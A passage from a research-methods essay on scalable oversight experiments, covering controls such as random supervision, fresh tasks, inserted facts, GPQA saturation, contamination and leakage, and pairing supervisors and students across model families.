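Researchers can measure how accurate the judge is on its own by running a separate naive baseline or by asking each judge before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did in their experiments. CAPA is one way to report similarity.

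The eight cases differ in which of these controls they used.

| Experiments | Most informative control | Control still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weak-to-strong training | image task without labels in pretraining | language tasks made after training |
| Similarity of mistakes | similarity measured before training | a change in similarity at equal capability |
| Anthropic's automated research | finished methods tried on new datasets | labels sealed during the search |
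| Debate with a judge | judge answering alone | newly written stories |
| Debate training | judge-only student as the floor | an equally good judge from another family |
| AI judges and related students | second judge from another family | human verdicts on many more answers |
| Random rewards | newly generated problems | the same models on both kinds of new problem |
| Traits in unrelated data | teacher and student with different bases | ordinary verdicts on real tasks as the signal |

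### Combining random supervision with new tasks

Random supervision and new tasks are more informative controls together than separately. For example, an experimenter could train copies of one student with either real or random supervision, then test every copy on both an old benchmark and new tasks.

| | Before training | After random supervision | After real supervision | Gain due to supervision |
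|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old benchmark | 60% | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| New tasks | 60% | 60% | 66% | 6 points |

The student's accuracy on the old benchmark rises from 60% to 80%, but random supervision alone produces 14 of those 20 points. Those 14 points require no information about the correct answers, so they should not be credited to the supervisor. Random supervision adds nothing on the new tasks, so the 14 points depend on something particular to the old benchmark. If the new tasks have the same format, the cause is probably contamination.

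If a student trained on correct answers reached 84% on the old benchmark, the PGR would be 0.83 with the untrained student as the floor and 0.60 with the randomly supervised student as the floor.

For yes-or-no labels, the experimenter can shuffle the supervisor's labels among the questions. This keeps the share of each answer the same but breaks the link between each label and its question. For the same purpose in reinforcement learning, the experimenter can replace the rewards with coin tosses weighted to give the same average.

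The design needs large tests and several training runs. With 500 new questions, the 6-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points if the two students' mistakes are unrelated, and less if they tend to miss the same questions. The comparison between the two rows of the table has a standard error of about 4 points. Variation between seeds adds further uncertainty to both.

### When the subtraction misleads

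Subtracting the student's score with random supervision from its score with real supervision can understate the effect of supervision, because memory and the supervisor can supply some of the same answers. Suppose a student initially gets 60 of 100 test questions right. Memory could supply 14 of the 40 missing answers and the supervisor could teach 10, with 4 answers in both groups. The student then scores 74 with random supervision and 80 with real supervision, a difference of 6. Without the memory, supervision would have added 10.

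Memory and supervision normally supply some of the same answers. If the answers each supplied were random, they would share 3.5 on average. This overlap would make the supervisor look less useful on an old benchmark than on new tasks of equal difficulty. The two rows in the earlier example agree exactly only because memory and supervision helped with different questions.

The subtraction can also overstate the gain from supervision when the student needs informative labels to use its memory. A student can't identify a familiar task from shuffled yes-or-no labels. It might stay at 60% on the old benchmark with shuffled labels and rise to 80% with real ones, and all 20 points would then be attributed to supervision. The problem would be visible only on the new tasks, where the gain is 6 points.

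In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a simplified setting in which pretraining has organised the strong model's features into separate groups. They prove that training on a weak model's labels for one task brings out the strong model's knowledge relevant to that task. If the gain required both the labels and the pretraining, there is no correct way to divide it between them. An experimenter can still report how much the student gains with and without earlier exposure.

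Random supervision may also lower the student's score. If real supervision raised the score on the new tasks from 60% to 66%, but shuffled labels lowered it to 50%, subtracting the shuffled-label score from the real-supervision score would give 16 points, although real supervision had added only 6. Every report should therefore include the score before training, and only a rise above that score is evidence of a gain without supervision.

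### Training from scratch on weak players' games

An experimenter can exclude most pretraining leakage by training a model only on data from weak sources. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, did this with chess games from Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models had 50 million parameters and learned to predict game records character by character, without being given the rules or the players' ratings.

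The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three difficulty levels. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its sources.

The improvement depends on how a model chooses its moves. A model that imitates many players learns the average of their habits, so if 40% of them play the best move in a position, it gives that move a probability of 40%. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player contributes equally, a model that draws its moves from these probabilities cannot do better than the best player. Lowering a setting called the temperature, τ, changes this. It replaces each probability *p* with a value proportional to

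*p*^(1/τ)

Suppose the best move has probability 0.4 and two bad moves have probability 0.3 each. The model plays the best move 40% of the time when τ is 1 and 90% of the time when τ is 0.1. When τ is close to zero, the model nearly always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

In games played by the model with a limit of 1000, lowering τ from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a few positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

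This is clean evidence that a student can outperform its sources without having seen better play. OpenAI's chess experiments could not provide such evidence because their pretraining data included games by strong players. A little information about good play may still have entered the training data here. The game records included results, which give a model information that the moves alone do not, and weak players probably copy some of their openings from stronger ones.

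A majority vote removes errors only if the sources make different mistakes. Moves in common positions varied less in the data with higher rating limits, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model failed to improve. An oversight experiment usually has a single supervisor, whose mistakes follow a pattern, so voting would often preserve them. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence of new reasoning.

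The design is hard to apply to language tasks because a model needs a huge amount of human text to learn language, and nobody can reliably sort that text by the writers' ability.

### Inserting knowledge with a known source

Researchers who need a pretrained model can fine-tune it on facts that exist nowhere else. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, with the names replaced by invented ones. The researchers created simulated experts, each with a set of correct and incorrect beliefs, and fine-tuned language models on paragraphs that stated those beliefs. The facts could not have appeared in the pretraining data, and the researchers knew which expert believed what.

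| What the experts knew | Model's accuracy | How it beat the experts |
|---|---|---|
| each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors | over 80% with 100 experts | majority vote |
| each knew 1% or 10% but wrote mostly about what they knew | nearly perfect with enough experts | relying on whoever knew the subject |
| no expert knew both of the facts a question required | 34% | combining facts from different experts |

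In the third test, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, and the question would ask for the birthplace of the company's founder. Abreu and colleagues checked how well a model could do without combining the experts' knowledge. One shortcut is to always name the most common answer of the right type, which requires only the second half of the question. They expected shortcuts to reach at most about 20% accuracy, so only the remaining 14 points are evidence of combination. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised accuracy to over 60%.

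Experimenters can also insert knowledge during pretraining and control how often it appears. *LECAT* (2026) describes a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on simple stories, with statements about two invented categories added at every hundredth sample. The statements linked one category, "valins", with being poor.

An oversight experiment could use the same method by teaching some invented facts to the student, some to the supervisor, some to both and some to neither. After weak-to-strong training, researchers would use each group of facts to answer a different question.

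| | Supervisor knows the fact | Supervisor does not know it |
|---|---|---|
| **Student knows the fact** | either could be the source | the student's own knowledge |
| **Student does not know it** | the supervisor's labels | guessing or an unplanned leak |

Goel and colleagues had to infer similar groups from which questions a ceiling model got wrong, and random differences between training runs made the result less clear. With inserted facts, the experimenter would know the groups in advance. Facts inserted into both models would also let the experimenter measure how much memory and supervision overlap, which the subtraction cannot do.

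Yao and colleagues vary this overlap continuously in a simulation. The correct solution is a direction *v*\*, and pretraining gives the student the direction

ρ*v*\* + √(1 − ρ²)*u*

where *u* is a random direction at right angles to *v*\*. If ρ is 1, pretraining has already supplied the solution, and if ρ is 0, it has supplied nothing useful. The supervisor's match with the solution stays at 0.5 throughout, so a systematic difference between students must come from pretraining. With a language model, an experimenter could get a similar effect by changing how often the invented facts appear in the training text.

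Inserted knowledge is limited mainly because oversight mostly requires skills, such as finding a flaw in a proof, which are much harder to invent and insert than facts. Inserted facts may also behave differently from what a model learns over a long pretraining. In Abreu and colleagues' third test, stating the single facts in more varied wording raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, so the way a fact is presented affects how well a model can use it.

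### GPQA as an oversight test

David Rein and colleagues created GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, partly for research on oversight. Experts wrote the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes the hope of Rein's team that the set's difficulty would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

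*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields answered 34% of GPQA questions correctly, even with web access and an average of over half an hour per question. Guessing would score 25%, and experts in the subject scored 65%. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when GPQA came out.

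Models now answer nearly all GPQA Diamond questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, at 96.3%. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, and the company has stopped testing new models on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated".

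Even small models can now answer most GPQA Diamond questions without help from debaters. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) tested panels of copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. The majority answer was correct on 74.2% of Diamond questions before the copies debated and on 77.8% afterwards. The panels corrected 9 of 51 wrong answers and switched from right to wrong on 2 of 147. If such a panel were the judge in an oversight experiment, only the 51 questions it initially got wrong could show whether it learned an answer from the debaters. Its starting score is higher than the experts' 65%, but the experts' figure covers all of GPQA, and Diamond leaves out every question that either expert checker got wrong.

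GPQA remains suitable for human judges because people without expert training still can't answer its questions. But a judge who simply believed GPT-6 Astra would be right about 96% of the time, so a better protocol could improve on this for only about seven of the 198 questions. Assigning one debater to argue for the wrong answer avoids this problem, but the experiment then tests whether people can resist a model that argues against its own view rather than whether they can catch its real mistakes.

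### Keeping questions secret and replacing old ones

Models have improved so much since 2023 that ability alone could explain the high GPQA scores, but the questions may also have leaked, since test questions are hard to keep out of training data. Some test authors add a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can search for to exclude the file. Developers can also search for the questions themselves.

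*Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that searching for known questions is not enough, because the search can miss discussions of the answers and records of models working through the problems. A reader with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini replied that Google filters out text with benchmark questions whether or not it has a canary string, and that this works well, though not perfectly.

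A question written after a model's training may still be equivalent to one in its training data, with different wording. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that developers try to remove exact copies of test questions, but that looser equivalents are extremely hard to detect. It also notes that training sets have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020, which makes such equivalents more likely. A program that generates random problems, like Wu and colleagues' arithmetic generator, protects better against recalled answers but covers a narrower range of tasks.

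Hard questions soon become easy for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives scores of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar games. New questions can also end up in the text used to train the next generation of models. An experimenter who compares two generations on the same questions may then mistake earlier exposure for progress in oversight.

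Older tests were convenient because they were text-only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in hours, and within human ability. Epoch AI suggests giving up at least one of these features. Oversight research needs a ground truth, so giving up ease of grading would be a serious loss. Using problems that humans haven't solved is more promising, because no training text contains the answers, and a program can check solutions to some of these problems. Epoch AI has collected open mathematics problems of this kind. However, they are hard to find, and an oversight experiment would need hundreds to measure a difference of a few points. Each problem also stops being useful for this purpose once somebody publishes a solution.

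### Which errors are usually largest

Experimenters who cannot apply every control need to know which leaks tend to matter most. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared several kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets, using conventional machine learning on tables of data, mainly logistic regression and random forests (groups of decision trees). Roth ran each analysis with and without one deliberate error and measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

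| Error | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Including test data when scaling or encoding the inputs | at most 0.005 |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Duplicating 10% of the test rows in the training data | 0.013 to 0.026 |
| Choosing the best of ten model configurations on test data | 0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.016 or 0.045 |

The two figures for seeds come from different experiments, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Still, decisions based on test scores inflated results far more than the data-preparation mistakes that textbooks emphasise. This is a reason to seal the labels before anyone starts comparing methods.

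Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because Roth compared the chosen configuration with one picked at random, and some configurations were better than others. On datasets with 10,000 rows, Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to these differences. A sealed test would preserve the real part of the gain and remove the rest.

Roth also concludes that the advantage from lucky seeds practically vanishes once a dataset has 5,000 rows, but the evidence for this threshold is weak. The advantage fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. Roth's explanation implies that the advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, in which case it would have fallen only to about 0.037. The larger sizes used a different selection of datasets, which may account for some of the drop.

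The choice of measure can also change which algorithm wins. Roth compared two algorithms on 100 datasets using six common performance measures, and on 31% of the datasets the winner depended on the measure. Experimenters should therefore choose a measure, a stopping rule and a number of runs before they see any scores.

The ranking may be different for language models. The conventional models in this study had no pretraining and no supervisor, so two of the largest concerns in oversight research did not apply. Duplicated rows most helped models that can memorise individual examples, such as unrestricted decision trees. Roth predicts that neural networks without safeguards against memorisation would be affected at least as much as random forests, but did not test any. Contamination could therefore rank higher in experiments with large language models, which can memorise a great deal.

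Roth also combined four errors in one analysis, and on 92% of the datasets the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. Subtracting a separate estimate for each leak from an oversight result could therefore remove too much, so a single comparison with all the leaks closed would be safer.

### The cost of changing the supervisor's family

A supervisor from another model family may also be better or worse at the task. If the student then learns more, its supervisor's mistakes may be less similar to its own, or the labels may be more accurate. The experimenter should measure each supervisor's accuracy before training and report how similar its mistakes are to the student's. For debate, Elasky and colleagues propose checking before deployment that the critic outperforms the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims.

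When one supervisor is better than the other, replacing it with a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint from the same family would be a fairer way to equalise them than corrupting some of its labels at random. This is because students ignore random mistakes much more easily than systematic ones, as OpenAI's tests with simple classifiers showed.

Another solution is to pair every supervisor with every student. In this invented example, the numbers are the students' gains in percentage points.

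| | Supervisor from family A | Supervisor from family B |
|---|---|---|
| **Student from family A** | 5 | 10 |
| **Student from family B** | 7 | 6 |

The first student gains 5 points more from the unrelated supervisor, and the second gains only 1 point more. The gaps differ because supervisor B is better at the task. Averaging cancels this advantage, since each supervisor and each student appears once among the related pairs and once among the unrelated pairs. Related pairs gain 5.5 points on average and unrelated pairs gain 8.5, so sharing a family reduces the gain by 3 points.

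This takes four training runs instead of two, and several times that many to average out differences between seeds. It also assumes that a better supervisor helps both students equally, which may not hold if one student is already more accurate than a supervisor.
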